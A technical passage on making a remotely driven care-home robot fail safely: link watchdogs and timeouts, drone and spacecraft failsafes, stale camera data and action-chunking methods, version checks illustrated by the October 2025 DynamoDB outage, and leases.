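
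### Treating the network as a black channel

Factories have sent safety signals over shared networks for years, and *Functional Safety and Communications* (Brown, 2024) explains the two methods their engineers distinguish. In a white channel, every part of the connection meets IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics. In a black channel, the parts in the middle don't have to meet it, and the devices at the two ends do all the checking. Only a black channel is realistic for the robot, because nobody can certify every router between a care home and a data centre.

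IEC 61784-3, *Industrial communication networks* (2024), covers how an industrial network can corrupt, lose or misdeliver a message. The OPC Foundation, an industry group, publishes a protocol built on the standard, and its *5.3 Safety measures* lists the checks that detect each error. The examples below are for the care-home robot.

| Error | Example | Checks that detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Interference changes 0.5 m/s to 1.5 m/s | Checksum |
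| Unintended repetition | A network switch sends an old "go" again | Sequence number, time limit |
| Wrong order | "Stop" overtakes the "go" that came before it | Sequence number |
| Loss | A "stop" never arrives | Sequence number, time limit |
| Unacceptable delay | A "go" arrives four seconds late | Time limit |
| Insertion | An extra message turns up in the stream | Sequence number |
| Misaddressing | The robot gets a command for the one next door | Identifier |
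| Masquerade | An ordinary message looks like a safety message | Sequence number, identifier, checksum |

A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from a message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. With a 32-bit checksum, random data passes about once in four billion times.

The time limit in the OPC design doesn't require synchronized clocks. The receiver starts its own timer, sends a numbered request, and waits for a reply with the same number, so the timer covers the whole round trip. This also detects growing delays that simple heartbeats miss. If the delay on a link gradually rises from 50 ms to two seconds, one-way heartbeats still arrive about every 100 ms and keep resetting the watchdog, but the replies arrive after the time limit.

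The receiver discards every faulty message. If errors come too often, it replaces the real values with fail-safe values, which are all zeros. Designers therefore have to give zero a safe meaning. A "corridor clear" signal is suitable because zero means the corridor isn't clear. A "person in corridor" signal would be dangerous because zero would mean the corridor is empty, even when the link had failed.

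OPC Foundation's *9.4 PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link* defines "too often" as a second wrong number, identifier or checksum within a set interval. The receiver then switches to the zeros until a person acknowledges the fault. With a six-minute interval, the rate of undetected errors on a single connection stays below 4 per billion hours, or about one every 28,000 years. Longer intervals give lower rates.

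These checks cover only the transport of the message, so a well-formed chunk with the wrong contents still passes them. The protocol doesn't cover security either. An attacker can also calculate a correct checksum, so a robot on the internet needs encryption and authentication as well. According to IEC, adding a safety protocol to an ordinary device doesn't make it a safety device. The builders can use the checks for messages from the data centre, but they shouldn't claim a safety rating for them. The full protocol makes more sense between the robot and something simpler, such as a wireless stop button at the nurses' station.

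Engineers have to know how a protocol fails, even if it is ready-made. Brown warns that many choose a communication system without understanding its failure modes.

### How long to wait

The robot's timeout has to be short enough to limit how far it travels after the link fails. If *v* is the robot's speed, *T* the timeout, *r* the time it takes the brakes to react and *a* the deceleration, the distance travelled after the last heartbeat is

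*v*(*T* + *r*) + *v*²/(2*a*).

Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 50 ms and brakes at 2 m/s², between the gentle and hard stops in the earlier examples. With a timeout of 300 ms, it travels 1.5 × 0.35 + 1.5²/4, or about 1.09 m, before it stops. Over that distance, the safety controller still brakes for obstacles that its own sensors detect. But the robot has no new instructions from the model, and the old ones may be taking it towards something those sensors can't detect, such as a step down.

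A shorter timeout causes more false alarms, in which the machine stops or asks for help when it would have succeeded unaided. Suppose the server sends 864,000 heartbeats a day and the network loses 1% of them, each independently. The chance of losing any given three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, so a timeout of three missed heartbeats causes about 0.9 false alarms a day. Shortening the timeout to two raises the chance to one in ten thousand and the false alarms to about 86 a day.

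| Timeout (illustrative) | Misses in a row | Distance to a stop | False alarms if losses are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 2 | 0.94 m | 86 a day |
| 300 ms | 3 | 1.09 m | 0.9 a day |
| 500 ms | 5 | 1.39 m | 1 in about 30 years |
| 1 s | 10 | 2.14 m | Practically none |

These are totals for a full day. A robot that drives for four hours would stop unnecessarily about 14 times a day with the 200 ms timeout and once a week with 300 ms. Having fewer unnecessary stops seems worth the extra 15 cm of travel.

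A timeout of exactly 300 ms is slightly too short, since the third heartbeat is due just as the timer runs out. Two lost heartbeats followed by one that is 5 ms late would also stop the robot. Adding 20 ms to the timeout prevents this and adds 3 cm of travel.

Network delay sets a lower limit on the timeout. For links that use request and reply, OPC Foundation's *8 Safety communication layer management* recommends a timeout at least as long as the sum of the worst-case delays of the request, the sender, the reply and the receiver. With a shorter timeout, the machine will stop needlessly. If the delays are 80 ms each way, 20 ms in the server and 10 ms in the robot (illustrative), the timeout should be at least 190 ms. Nobody can guarantee a worst-case delay over Wi-Fi and the public internet, so the robot's designers have to measure the delays, choose a timeout that nearly all of them fall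 within, and accept that the robot will stop for the rest.

According to the same document, the robot may take up to twice the timeout, plus one cycle of its safety controller, to respond to a stop signal from elsewhere, such as the button at the nurses' station. In the worst case, the button's transmitter answers a request just before the nurse presses the button, and that answer reaches the robot just before the timer runs out. The robot then restarts the timer and sends another request. If that request or its answer is lost, the timer must run out fully before the robot reacts. With a 300 ms timeout and a 10 ms cycle, the worst-case response takes 610 ms, and the robot travels about 1.55 m before it stops. A designer who allowed for only one timeout would underestimate the stopping distance by almost half a metre.

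### When losses come in bursts

The false-alarm figures are based on the assumption that heartbeat losses are independent. On Wi-Fi they usually aren't, because heartbeats are lost together when the robot enters a lift, passes a metal door, or switches access points.

Suppose the network still loses 1% of heartbeats, but always five in a row. The 8,640 losses a day then form 1,728 bursts, and each one sets off the 300 ms watchdog. The robot stops about 2,000 times as often as estimated for independent losses. If the same 1% came as a single 14-minute outage, the robot would stop once. The average loss rate is therefore almost useless for choosing a timeout. Designers need to know how long the gaps last, which they can measure by driving the robot around the building for a week or two and logging the time between heartbeats.

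HMS Networks' *Comparison of safety protocols and their performance in wireless networks* similarly argues that the designers of factory safety protocols assumed robust, fixed networks, and that mobile robots have created new requirements. HMS sells industrial networking equipment and has an interest in the subject, but the point seems plausible because wireless connections can drop as a device moves.

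If the log shows many gaps of 0.5 to 0.8 s, a longer timeout would let the robot travel too far unless it also drove more slowly. At 0.86 m/s with a 1 s timeout, the robot still stops within 1.09 m. The builders could apply the lower speed limit only in parts of the building with poor reception. They could also add access points, or use a mobile network as a second connection.

### How drones respond in stages

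A drone in the air can't simply switch off, so its response to a lost link comes in stages. With PX4, a drone under manual control goes through these:

1. For a short time after the last command, it keeps flying on the last stick position.
2. When the timeout expires, it holds its position. A drone with rotors hovers, while a fixed-wing aircraft circles. This gives the link time to return and the pilot time to react.
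3. If the link is still down after a second delay, the drone carries out the action its owner selected, such as flying home or landing where it is.

If several things fail at once, the drone takes the most severe of the selected actions.

ArduPilot has a similar sequence for fixed-wing aircraft. In the first stage, the aircraft circles by default, partly because a change in its orientation may bring the signal back. If the signal comes back during this stage, the aircraft resumes what it was doing. In the second stage, it returns to its launch point and continues home even if the signal comes back, until the pilot selects another mode.

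Timeouts vary widely. ArduPilot's underwater vehicles wait 5 s by default for a heartbeat from the ground station. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, from DeltaQuad's drone manual, gives a default of 60 s before the aircraft flies home. The care-home robot waits 0.3 s. A drone on a planned route steers itself and uses the data link mostly for supervision, so a minute without contact may be harmless. The care-home robot receives its movement commands over the link. The right timeout depends on what the link carries, and one machine may need several timeouts.

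A staged response can also start at a bad moment. ArduPilot warns that an aircraft on the ground could lose contact with its ground station, enter failsafe mode and start its motor near someone working on it. The software tries to check that the aircraft is flying first, but ArduPilot still advises using a separate motor switch or removing the propeller for ground tests.

If the care-home robot loses its connection in a corridor, it might brake after 300 ms, wait ten seconds for the link to return, then use its own sensors to pull in to the wall (these times are illustrative). It then has to call staff without the failed link, such as with a buzzer. If it is holding a cup of hot tea above a resident, it should skip the ten-second wait and retreat immediately.

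### How spacecraft wait for a command

Spacecraft far from Earth use a much slower watchdog, the command-loss timer. It typically runs for days, and every valid command from Earth resets it. If it reaches zero, the onboard software treats this as a possible failure of the spacecraft's own radio equipment. It then tries alternatives in turn, such as pointing an antenna at Earth or switching to a backup receiver, and waits for a command after each step. The response is mainly meant to restore contact, because a probe near Jupiter cannot fly home as a drone can when it loses its link.

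Voyager 2 had a false alarm of this kind in April 1978, after its controllers had sent the NASA probe no commands for about a week. The timer ran out, and the probe switched to its backup receiver although the main one was working. The backup had a faulty part and couldn't follow changes in the signal's frequency. The probe later switched back to the main receiver, which then failed for good. Engineers have had to use the faulty backup ever since and tune their transmissions to suit it.

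Voyager's timer couldn't distinguish a broken radio from controllers who had sent nothing. Regular heartbeats remove that ambiguity because the sender transmits them even when it has no new commands. A false alarm can still do harm, so the backup also has to work. Voyager's engineers discovered the fault in their backup only when the probe switched to it.

### What an onboard model can take over

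A small model on the robot could keep it useful during a longer outage. Nishio's VLA Handover, the 2026 system described earlier, already has a small onboard model that can call a large one on a server for help. Its simulation results imply that the small model alone succeeded roughly 13 to 26 percentage points less often than the large one. A similar drop is likely when a robot loses its link.

The extra failures would occur mostly when the small model would have requested help. If the link is down, the request gets no answer, and the robot might carry on with the small model's uncertain plan. The robot should treat an unanswered request as a reason to stop.

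A fallback controller is a simpler, better verified controller that takes over when the main one is not trusted. A small VLA model is simpler than a large one but not better verified. Like the large model, it can produce a well-formed but wrong action chunk, and it uses the same cameras, so it shouldn't be responsible for making the robot safe. The watchdog, the brakes and the stored retreat do that, and the onboard model can start work once the robot has stopped in a safe state.

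| Task while the link is down | Onboard model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put down an empty cup on a clear table | Yes, if nobody is within reach | A mistake breaks a cup |
| Leave the corridor at 0.5 m/s | Only to recognise obstacles | Ordinary navigation software can do the driving, and testers can check it more thoroughly |
| Move a hot cup away from a resident | No | The stored retreat does this |
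| Hand a cup to a resident | No | A mistake could hurt someone, and the better model can't help |
| Accept a new request | No | The robot would spend longer away from its safe state |
| Enter a lift | No | Reception is likely to be worse inside, and the robot could trap people there |

The small model's permission to control the robot should also expire. For example, the robot could park and wait after two minutes, even if the small model seems to be working well. When the link returns, the server should take over only while the arm is at rest. The two models may have planned different movements, and switching mid-movement could make the arm jerk.

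## Recognising old observations and outdated plans

A robot can act on old information even when its link is working. Suppose the care-home robot's camera software crashes and keeps returning the last frame it captured. The robot sends that frame to the data centre twice a second, the heartbeats arrive on time, and the model promptly returns a valid chunk for every request. The watchdog doesn't trigger because no message is missing, but each chunk suits the room as it looked when the camera froze.

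Stale data was correct when captured but is too old for the decision that depends on it. A frozen camera is an extreme case, but even in normal operation every movement relies on past observations. The designer has to know how old those observations are and how old they can safely be.

### How old the picture is when the arm moves

*VLALagBench* defines observation staleness as the average time between capturing an image and carrying out an action based on it. Suppose the model's answer takes *L* control steps to arrive, and the robot then carries out *H* actions from the chunk. The first action runs *L* steps after the picture, the second *L* + 1 steps after it, and the last *L* + *H* − 1. The average is

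(*H* − 1)/2 + *L*.

At 20 control steps a second, each step lasts 50 ms. With five actions per chunk and a delay of two steps (100 ms), the average staleness is 2 + 2 = 4 steps, or 200 ms. An object moving at 0.1 m/s travels 2 cm in that time. By the fifth action, the observation is 300 ms old and the object has moved 3 cm.

The care-home robot carries out 25 commands from each chunk, spaced 20 ms apart. With an illustrative delay of 200 ms, the picture each command is based on is 440 ms old on average and 680 ms old for the last command. A resident walking at 1 m/s covers 68 cm in 680 ms. Even if the model responded instantly, the average age would be 240 ms because of the chunk's length, which a faster network can't change.

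### What a tenth of a second costs

VLALagBench bases its main tests on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Nothing in LIBERO moves unless the robot moves it, so a slow model takes longer but is no more likely to fail. VLALagBench therefore moves each task's target around a closed path at a constant speed of up to 0.2 m/s. The four tasks are dropping a packet of cream cheese into a moving basket, setting a bowl down on a moving plate, picking a bowl off a moving cabinet, and pulling open a drawer in a moving cabinet.

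One study tested three VLA models with delays from 0 to 250 ms, making 200 attempts in each setting. It extended the time limit to compensate for the delays, so that a slow model didn't fail merely because it ran out of time.

With the model π0.5 and targets moving at 0.1 m/s, a 100 ms delay cut the success rate for setting down the bowl from 71.5% to 40.5%. The rate for picking it up fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were almost still, at 1 mm/s, even a 200 ms delay changed success rates by only a few percentage points, so a developer who tests a robot on a table where nothing moves would miss the problem.

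Delay also impaired DynamicVLA, which was trained on moving objects, whereas developers had trained the other models only on still scenes. When the researchers repeated two tasks with DynamicVLA in a second simulator, a delay of 240 ms reduced the target speed at which it succeeded half the time from 0.21 to 0.13 m/s for dropping a can into a box and from 0.080 to 0.047 m/s for picking one up.

They also tested a real arm, with five attempts per setting. It never failed with still targets. With a small bag moving at 2 cm/s, it succeeded in three of five attempts at a delay of 267 ms and in none at 467 ms. Five attempts are too few to give a reliable rate, but success fell with longer delays, as in the simulations.

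### Old pictures and pauses harm different tasks

In these tests the robot stood still while it waited for each chunk, so delay did harm both by making the picture older and by making the arm pause repeatedly.

Old pictures cause the most trouble when the task needs precision. The bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, so if the plate moves another 2 cm before the arm acts, two-thirds of the tolerance is gone. The basket's opening is 12.2 cm wide, so the same 2 cm matters much less there.

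Pauses matter most when the arm has to keep up with a moving object. The models move the arm at nearly the same speed regardless of the target's speed, because they learned from demonstrations with still objects. Pausing for 200 ms between chunks cut the arm's average approach speed to the basket by 34%, and the arm fell behind. The same thing happens with the drawer, since the gripper has to stay with the handle while pulling it.

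The researchers separated the two effects with a formula that treats delay as if it made the target faster. The target's real speed is multiplied by

*λ* = 1 + *a*(*s* − *s*₀)/*s*₀ + *bI*/*H*,

where *s* is the staleness, *s*₀ is the staleness with no delay, and *I* is the number of steps the robot spends waiting per chunk. The researchers fitted *a*, the sensitivity to old pictures, and *b*, the sensitivity to pauses, to each task. The last column below applies the formula to a target at 0.1 m/s with *H* = 5 and a delay of 100 ms.

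| Task (π0.5) | *a* (old pictures) | *b* (pauses) | As hard as a target with no delay at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop into basket | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.13 m/s |
| Set down on plate | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.15 m/s |
| Pick up bowl | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.13 m/s |
| Open drawer | −0.03 | 1.41 | 0.15 m/s |

For π0.5, the formula predicted success rates at delays not used to fit it, with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points. It worked less well for another model, GR00T N1.7, which was already sensitive to the target's starting position. Builders should fit the formula to their own model and task before relying on it.

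The care-home robot needs both precision and continuous motion to take a cup from a resident's moving hand. Getting pictures faster or moving more smoothly would each solve only part of the problem.

### Computing the next chunk while moving

In the simplest schedule, which is synchronous, the robot carries out part of a chunk, stops, and waits for the next one. In an asynchronous schedule, it requests the next chunk while still moving. The first *L* actions in that chunk are out of date by the time it arrives, so the robot skips them.

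The researchers compared two asynchronous schedules. In the "lazy" schedule, the robot requests the next chunk just early enough for it to arrive when the current actions run out. In the "continuous" schedule, it sends a new request as soon as the previous chunk arrives. The figures below follow from their definitions, assuming a delay of 100 ms and 20 steps a second. The first two rows also assume five actions per chunk.

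| Schedule | Pause per chunk | Average age of the picture | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 100 ms | 200 ms | 2.9 |
| Lazy | None | 200 ms | 4 |
| Continuous | None | 125 ms | 10 |

The lazy schedule removes the pauses without making the images newer. With a basket moving at 0.1 m/s and a delay of 200 ms, switching to the lazy schedule raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5%. GR00T N1.7's success rate rose by only two percentage points.

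Setting down the bowl requires newer pictures, which the continuous schedule supplies if the delay is short. When the plate moved at 0.125 m/s, π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time with the continuous schedule and a 50 ms delay. It succeeded 51.5% of the time with a synchronous schedule and no delay, because it used five actions from every picture. At a delay of 200 ms, neither asynchronous schedule reliably restored the bowl tasks to their zero-delay success rate.

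The continuous schedule also needs more computing capacity, and it switches between chunks more often, which can make the arm jerk. Long delays are also a problem because they force the robot to use the later part of each chunk. At a delay of 250 ms, success with an almost still basket fell from 93% to 76% under both asynchronous schedules, but by only two points under the synchronous schedule. If nothing near the robot is moving, standing still and waiting can be better.

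### Joining one chunk to the next

Switching chunks in mid-movement is risky because two good plans may be incompatible. Suppose the arm has to get past a vase, and the old chunk goes over it while the new one goes under it. Switching abruptly jerks the arm, and averaging the two chunks sends it into the vase.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduced real-time chunking to prevent this. The method works with models that generate a chunk of actions by refining random numbers in several steps.

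1. The robot keeps following the old chunk while the model computes the new one.
2. The software estimates how many commands the robot will carry out in the meantime, using the longest of its recent delays.
3. At each refining step, the method pulls the start of the new chunk towards those commands, which it treats as fixed.
4. It pulls the next stretch towards the old chunk too, but more and more weakly, so the model can still correct the plan.
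5. The model fills in the rest freely.

The pull on the command at position *i* has a weight between 0 and 1. Let *K* be the number of commands in a chunk, *d* the number carried out during the delay, and *s* the number of new commands beyond the end of the old chunk. The weight is 1 for the first *d* commands and 0 for the last *s*. For the commands in between, it is *c*(e^*c* − 1)/(e − 1), where *c* = (*K* − *s* − *i*)/(*K* − *s* − *d* + 1) and *i* counts from zero. For the care-home robot, *K* = 50, *s* = 25 and, with a 200 ms delay, *d* = 10. The first ten commands have a weight of 1, the eleventh 0.85, the eighteenth 0.19 and the twenty-fifth almost 0.

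Black and Galliker work at Physical Intelligence, which develops π0.5, and the team tested the method with that model on a two-armed robot. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. Over 480 trials, the researchers added 0, 100 or 200 ms to the normal delay. The robot did the same amount of work per minute at every delay with real-time chunking, but steadily less as the delay grew with the synchronous schedule. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the arms shake so badly at the added delays that the robot's protective stop activated.

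Real-time chunking gives the robot smooth motion, but the picture it acts on is just as old. The robot also can't change the fixed commands in response to anything new. If someone reaches for the cup just after the robot has captured a picture, the next chunk can't take that into account. The old chunk must also last until the new one arrives, which allows 25 commands, or half a second, with the care-home robot's figures.

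### Telling the model where the arm will be

When a robot asks for a new chunk of commands, it can calculate where its arm will be when the chunk arrives, because it already knows which commands it will carry out in the meantime. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the model this future arm position together with the current picture. If the arm is at 10 cm and two more commands will each move it 1 cm, the model plans from 12 cm.

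Changing the input alone doesn't work well because VLA models tend to ignore the arm position and rely on the picture. The researchers therefore retrained the models on examples that paired the same picture with several later arm positions, each with its own correct movement, so the models had to use the position to get the movement right.

The researchers also calculated the longest time the robot could take to react to a change. With a synchronous schedule, if something changes just after a picture is taken, the robot can't respond until the model finishes, the robot carries out the whole chunk, and the model runs again. If the chunk lasts *D* and the model takes *L*, now measured in milliseconds, this takes *D* + 2*L*. With back-to-back requests, it takes 2*L*. On a fast desktop graphics card, an RTX 5090, these times came to 559 ms and 59 ms. For the care-home robot, with 500 ms of commands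 per chunk and a 200 ms delay, they would be 900 ms and 400 ms.

In a table-tennis test, a robot returned 11 of 20 serves with VLASH and none with the synchronous schedule, plain asynchronous switching or real-time chunking. In whack-a-mole, its average score was 28.8 with VLASH, 11.0 with real-time chunking and 3.2 with the synchronous schedule. The model ran on a laptop for both games, so the results don't show how well the method works with a distant server.

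VLASH still uses an old picture. In *FutureRTC*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) try to correct this by predicting how the scene will look when the new chunk starts. Their software works out how the arm's planned movement will shift parts of the image, then fills in what the arm will uncover. This makes sense for changes the robot causes, but a prediction based on the robot's own commands can't include a resident's hand that enters the view after the last picture.

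### Longer delays from remote models

The network makes this harder. In one VLALagBench comparison, researchers simulated the delays of different computers as a robot set a bowl on a plate moving at 0.075 m/s, using the best schedule for each computer. The robot succeeded in 95.0% of trials with a nearby server on fast Wi-Fi (38 ms delay), 84.5% with an onboard computer (73 ms) and 41.5% with a server in a distant cloud (218 ms).

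*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the delays measured when a real robot used a server on the local network. The model took 76 to 80 ms, the network 34 to 40 ms, and processing and saving data 10 to 20 ms, for a total of about 122 to 140 ms. Counting only the model's time would underestimate the delay by more than a third.

They also tested real-time chunking, and their results differed from those of its inventors. When they added up to 150 ms of delay, its performance got much worse, while plain asynchronous switching held up comparatively well. Differences between the set-ups could explain this. Their robot ran at 15 commands a second instead of 50, and the objects included a Rubik's cube only 1 cm narrower than the open gripper. The method's extra calculations took 55 to 64 ms on their system, compared with about 21 ms in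 the original tests. Each team also had its own method to promote, so a builder should measure real-time chunking's performance on the actual robot.

Wang and colleagues' own method trains the model to focus on the part of each chunk that the robot will carry out. On the hardest of three grasping tasks, without added delay, the robot completed 81% of the steps with this method, compared with 75% with real-time chunking and 67% with the synchronous schedule.

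When delays reach half a second or more, the cloud and the robot need to divide the work differently. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* presents CloudEdgeVLA, in which the large model in the cloud returns a description of the task instead of movements. A small network on the robot chooses the movement using the latest description and a new camera image. In training, the researchers gave the cloud model both current and old images and required the correct current movement each time. This led it to encode things that change slowly, such as which object to pick up.

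On a real arm in a changing scene, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in nine of ten attempts with 400 ms added to the round trip, while VLASH succeeded in three. With a second added, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in seven and VLASH in none. Tang and colleagues had tested VLASH in LIBERO only with delays of up to three control steps, so a second is far outside its intended range. Still, using a new picture on the robot seems the most promising approach for a machine like the care-home robot, which may often face such delays. The robot would need a computer able to run the small network, which can also make mistakes.

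### Timestamps and age limits

All of these methods help the robot work with old pictures. It also needs to reject pictures that are too old, and the first step is to timestamp every picture.

The camera should timestamp each frame when it captures it. If the software adds the timestamp when it passes the frame on, a frozen camera produces old pictures with new timestamps. The data centre should copy the timestamp into the chunk it sends back. The robot can then subtract it from the current time to get the picture's age, including the time it took to travel to the data centre and back. Both times come from the robot's own clock, so the data centre's clock doesn't have to be right.

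When a picture comes from another device, such as a camera on the corridor ceiling, the clocks have to agree, as with time-stamped commands. If the designers can guarantee agreement only to within 50 ms, they should subtract 50 ms from the age limit.

If an object moves at speed *v* and the task can tolerate a position error of *x*, an observation of the object is useful for at most *x*/*v*. With illustrative figures, a robot that can tolerate an error of 70 cm around a person walking at 1 m/s has a limit of 700 ms. For a hand moving at 0.5 m/s, with a tolerance of 5 cm, the limit is 100 ms.

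The expiry time on each command should count from when the picture was taken. If it counted from when the server sent the command, a command based on an old picture could seem new when the model was slow. With a delay of 200 ms, the last command uses a picture 680 ms old, which is just within the 700 ms limit. If the delay rises to 400 ms, the first 16 commands are still acceptable and the last nine are too old.

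The robot's pictures would be 240 ms old on average even if the model responded instantly, which exceeds the 100 ms limit for the hand. No setting of the age check therefore makes the remote model suitable for guiding the gripper near a moving hand. The robot has to hold the cup still and let the resident take it, or rely on onboard sensors and a low limit on force.

### Comparing the picture with the robot's own movement

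A timestamp can be wrong, and a frozen camera may keep putting new timestamps on an old image, so the robot can also check what the image shows. If its arm has moved 10 cm to the left but the gripper hasn't moved in the image, the image is probably old.

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor built on this idea, which uses fixed rules instead of a learned failure detector and needs no change to the VLA model. The monitor calculates from the joint angles and recent commands where the gripper should appear in each camera's image. It then finds where the gripper does appear and compares its position, and the direction and distance of its movement, with what was expected. It also checks the timestamps, looks for repeated images, and estimates whether the current image matches an earlier arm position. It combines these results into a risk score.

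If the picture is late by a limited amount, the software shifts it towards where the gripper should be, gets a new chunk from the model, and checks that the movement is smooth and consistent in direction. It can also slow the arm or use fewer commands from the chunk. If the picture seems frozen, the software stops the task. The arm may move back slightly once, and then it holds still.

The researchers tested the system with π0 on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 attempts at each, or 2,000 for every figure in the table.

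| Disturbance | No protection | Ask for new chunks more often | Pause on old timestamps or repeated images | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Pictures always three frames late | 76.2% | 70.7% | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| Commands drift off course | 83.1% | 89.9% | 84.9% | 90.1% |
| A pattern covers part of the picture | 49.3% | 32.4% | 48.5% | 90.3% |

The method that scored 0.0% stopped the arm whenever a picture was too old and released it when a fresh one arrived. Every picture was three frames late, so no fresh one ever came and the robot never finished a task. Without any protection, it would have succeeded about three times out of four.

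An age limit must be longer than the robot's normal delay. If that delay is already too long for the task, pausing can't help, and the robot has to move more slowly or use another source of information. If a pause lasts more than a few seconds, the robot should treat it as a failure and go to its safe state.

In another 2,000 attempts, the researchers froze both cameras' images partway through. Without protection, π0 completed 3% of the tasks, apparently by luck, and kept moving without useful images in the rest. With ActFovea, all 2,000 attempts ended in what the researchers call "timely safe failure". The arm carried out an average of two small commands after the software detected the frozen images, compared with 259 when the stopping function was switched off.

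The method that paused on old timestamps had a 100% "unprotected failure" rate in this test, but the label is misleading because it covers every unsuccessful attempt that didn't reach the defined final stop in time. The robot paused at 96.55% of its decision points but had no rule for ending the attempt.

All of these results come from simulations with disturbances that the researchers designed. With a real camera, the light changes, motion blurs the image, and objects such as cups sometimes hide the gripper. The comparison also works only while the robot is moving, because when the arm is still, a frozen image looks the same as a live image of a room where nothing moves. A frame counter inside the camera would help, as would a check for image noise, which makes live frames differ slightly even when nothing moves.

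Yu and colleagues also state that the system gives no formal guarantee against collisions. "Safe failure" means that the arm moves very little, which isn't always safe for the care-home robot. If the arm stops while holding a cup of hot tea above a resident's lap, it still needs the stored retreat. If the gripper is touching someone, even the small backward movement could do harm.

### When the plan is older than the picture

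A chunk is out of date within a second, but a plan can last for minutes or hours, so more can change before the robot finishes it. Suppose a scheduling agent plans a tea round for rooms 3, 5 and 9. A nurse then cancels the tea for room 5 because the resident is about to have an operation. If the old plan reaches the robot after the new one, perhaps because the network resent it, the robot will take tea to a resident who should be fasting.

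Version numbers prevent this. The agent gives each plan a higher number than the last, and the robot refuses any plan with a lower number than its current one. Unlike timestamps, version numbers don't depend on clocks. But the robot has to check the number at the right moment, as Amazon discovered on the night of 19 October 2025.

Amazon traced the outage to the system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many of the company's other cloud services rely on. One program, the Planner, writes numbered plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Several copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans. Before starting, each Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in use.

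That night, in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, events happened in this order:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, found that it was newer, and began to apply it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
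4. The second Enactor started its routine clean-up and deleted plans that were much older than the one it had just applied. These included the plan that was now in use.

The deletion removed every internet address for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the system in a state that the Enactors couldn't repair, so engineers had to repair it. Customers and Amazon's own services couldn't make new connections to the database for almost three hours. Amazon switched off both programs worldwide until it could fix the fault.

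The harm came from the delay between the check and the action. No message was corrupt, the old plan had been a good one, and each program worked as its designers intended. Programmers prevent such harm by making the check part of the action. The program sends a single request to replace the plan only if the current version is still 41. The database compares and writes in one step, and rejects the request if the version has changed. A software agent that edits a resident's drink order should work the same way.

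### Permissions that run out

Sometimes two machines must not act at the same time, such as two robots that need the same lift. A lease is a permission that expires unless its holder renews it. If one robot breaks down while it holds the lease for the lift, the lease expires and the other robot can use the lift.

Leases have the same weakness as Amazon's check. Suppose robot A has a 30-second lease, and its program freezes for 40 seconds. The lift gives a new lease to robot B. Robot A's program then resumes at its next instruction, and the robot drives in although its lease has expired. Checking the lease just before moving makes this much less likely, but the program could still freeze between the check and the movement. A safer design gives each lease a higher number than the last and has the lift's controller check that number. The controller opens the door for B's number and ignores requests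 with A's.

The motors also need a safeguard, because robot A could still drive through an open door after its lease expires. Its safety controller can track the lease itself and brake the wheels when it expires. To allow for message delays, the robot should time the lease from when it sent the request, not from when the answer arrived. The lease then expires slightly earlier on the robot than on the lift, provided their clocks run at about the same rate.

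The Amazon outage also shows what can happen when many leases run out together. A system that manages the company's physical servers holds a lease on each one and needs DynamoDB to renew it regularly. During the outage the leases gradually expired. Programs already running on the servers continued, but Amazon couldn't start new virtual machines on servers without a lease. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many leases that the work timed out before it could finish, and engineers needed about three more hours to restore them. Even in a care home with only ten robots, designers should make the robots renew their leases at different times and wait a little longer after each failed attempt.

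### Checking again just before acting

Even a current plan may not match the room. The plan "take the cup from the table and put it on the tray" works only if the cup is on the table, nobody is holding it, and the tray has space. The robot should record these preconditions with the plan and check them again just before each step.

Unlike a database, a robot can't check a condition and act on it in one step. Its gripper might take 300 ms to close, and a person's hand can get in the way during that time. The robot should therefore make its last check as late as possible, keep checking while it moves, and close the gripper gently enough not to injure a hand it fails to detect. If possible, the check should use a different source from the original observation. For example, a weight sensor in a tray can detect a cup already there even if the camera image is frozen.

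Remembered movements need the same treatment. A robot might save a movement that worked and repeat it in a similar scene to avoid calling the model. But the movement also depends on conditions that a similar picture doesn't confirm, such as the height of the table, the weight of the cup and the calibration of the arm. The builders should save these conditions with the movement, and delete the movement when they change the gripper or recalibrate the joints. The stored retreat is also a remembered movement. If the builders tested it with an empty tray, the robot must keep a space free on the tray whenever it carries a hot drink, because it may not have time to find one later.

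A software agent's memory can go out of date in the same way. Suppose it noted in March that a resident drinks ordinary tea, and a speech therapist changed that to thickened drinks yesterday. Checking the note alone would not reveal that it is out of date. If a wrong fact could hurt someone, the agent should remember where to find the current answer and look it up before every delivery.

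## Checking model and API outputs before acting on them

A chunk based on a fresh picture can still send the arm somewhere harmful, so the robot should check each reply before any of it reaches the motors. Ando, of Panasonic, argues in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* that robots should treat a VLA model's output as a proposal that other software can reject. Ando suggests a standard form for these proposals, which gives the checking software something to compare the movement with. The form states the aim, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the limits on speed and force, an expiry time, and what to do if a check fails.

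### Six gates for one reply

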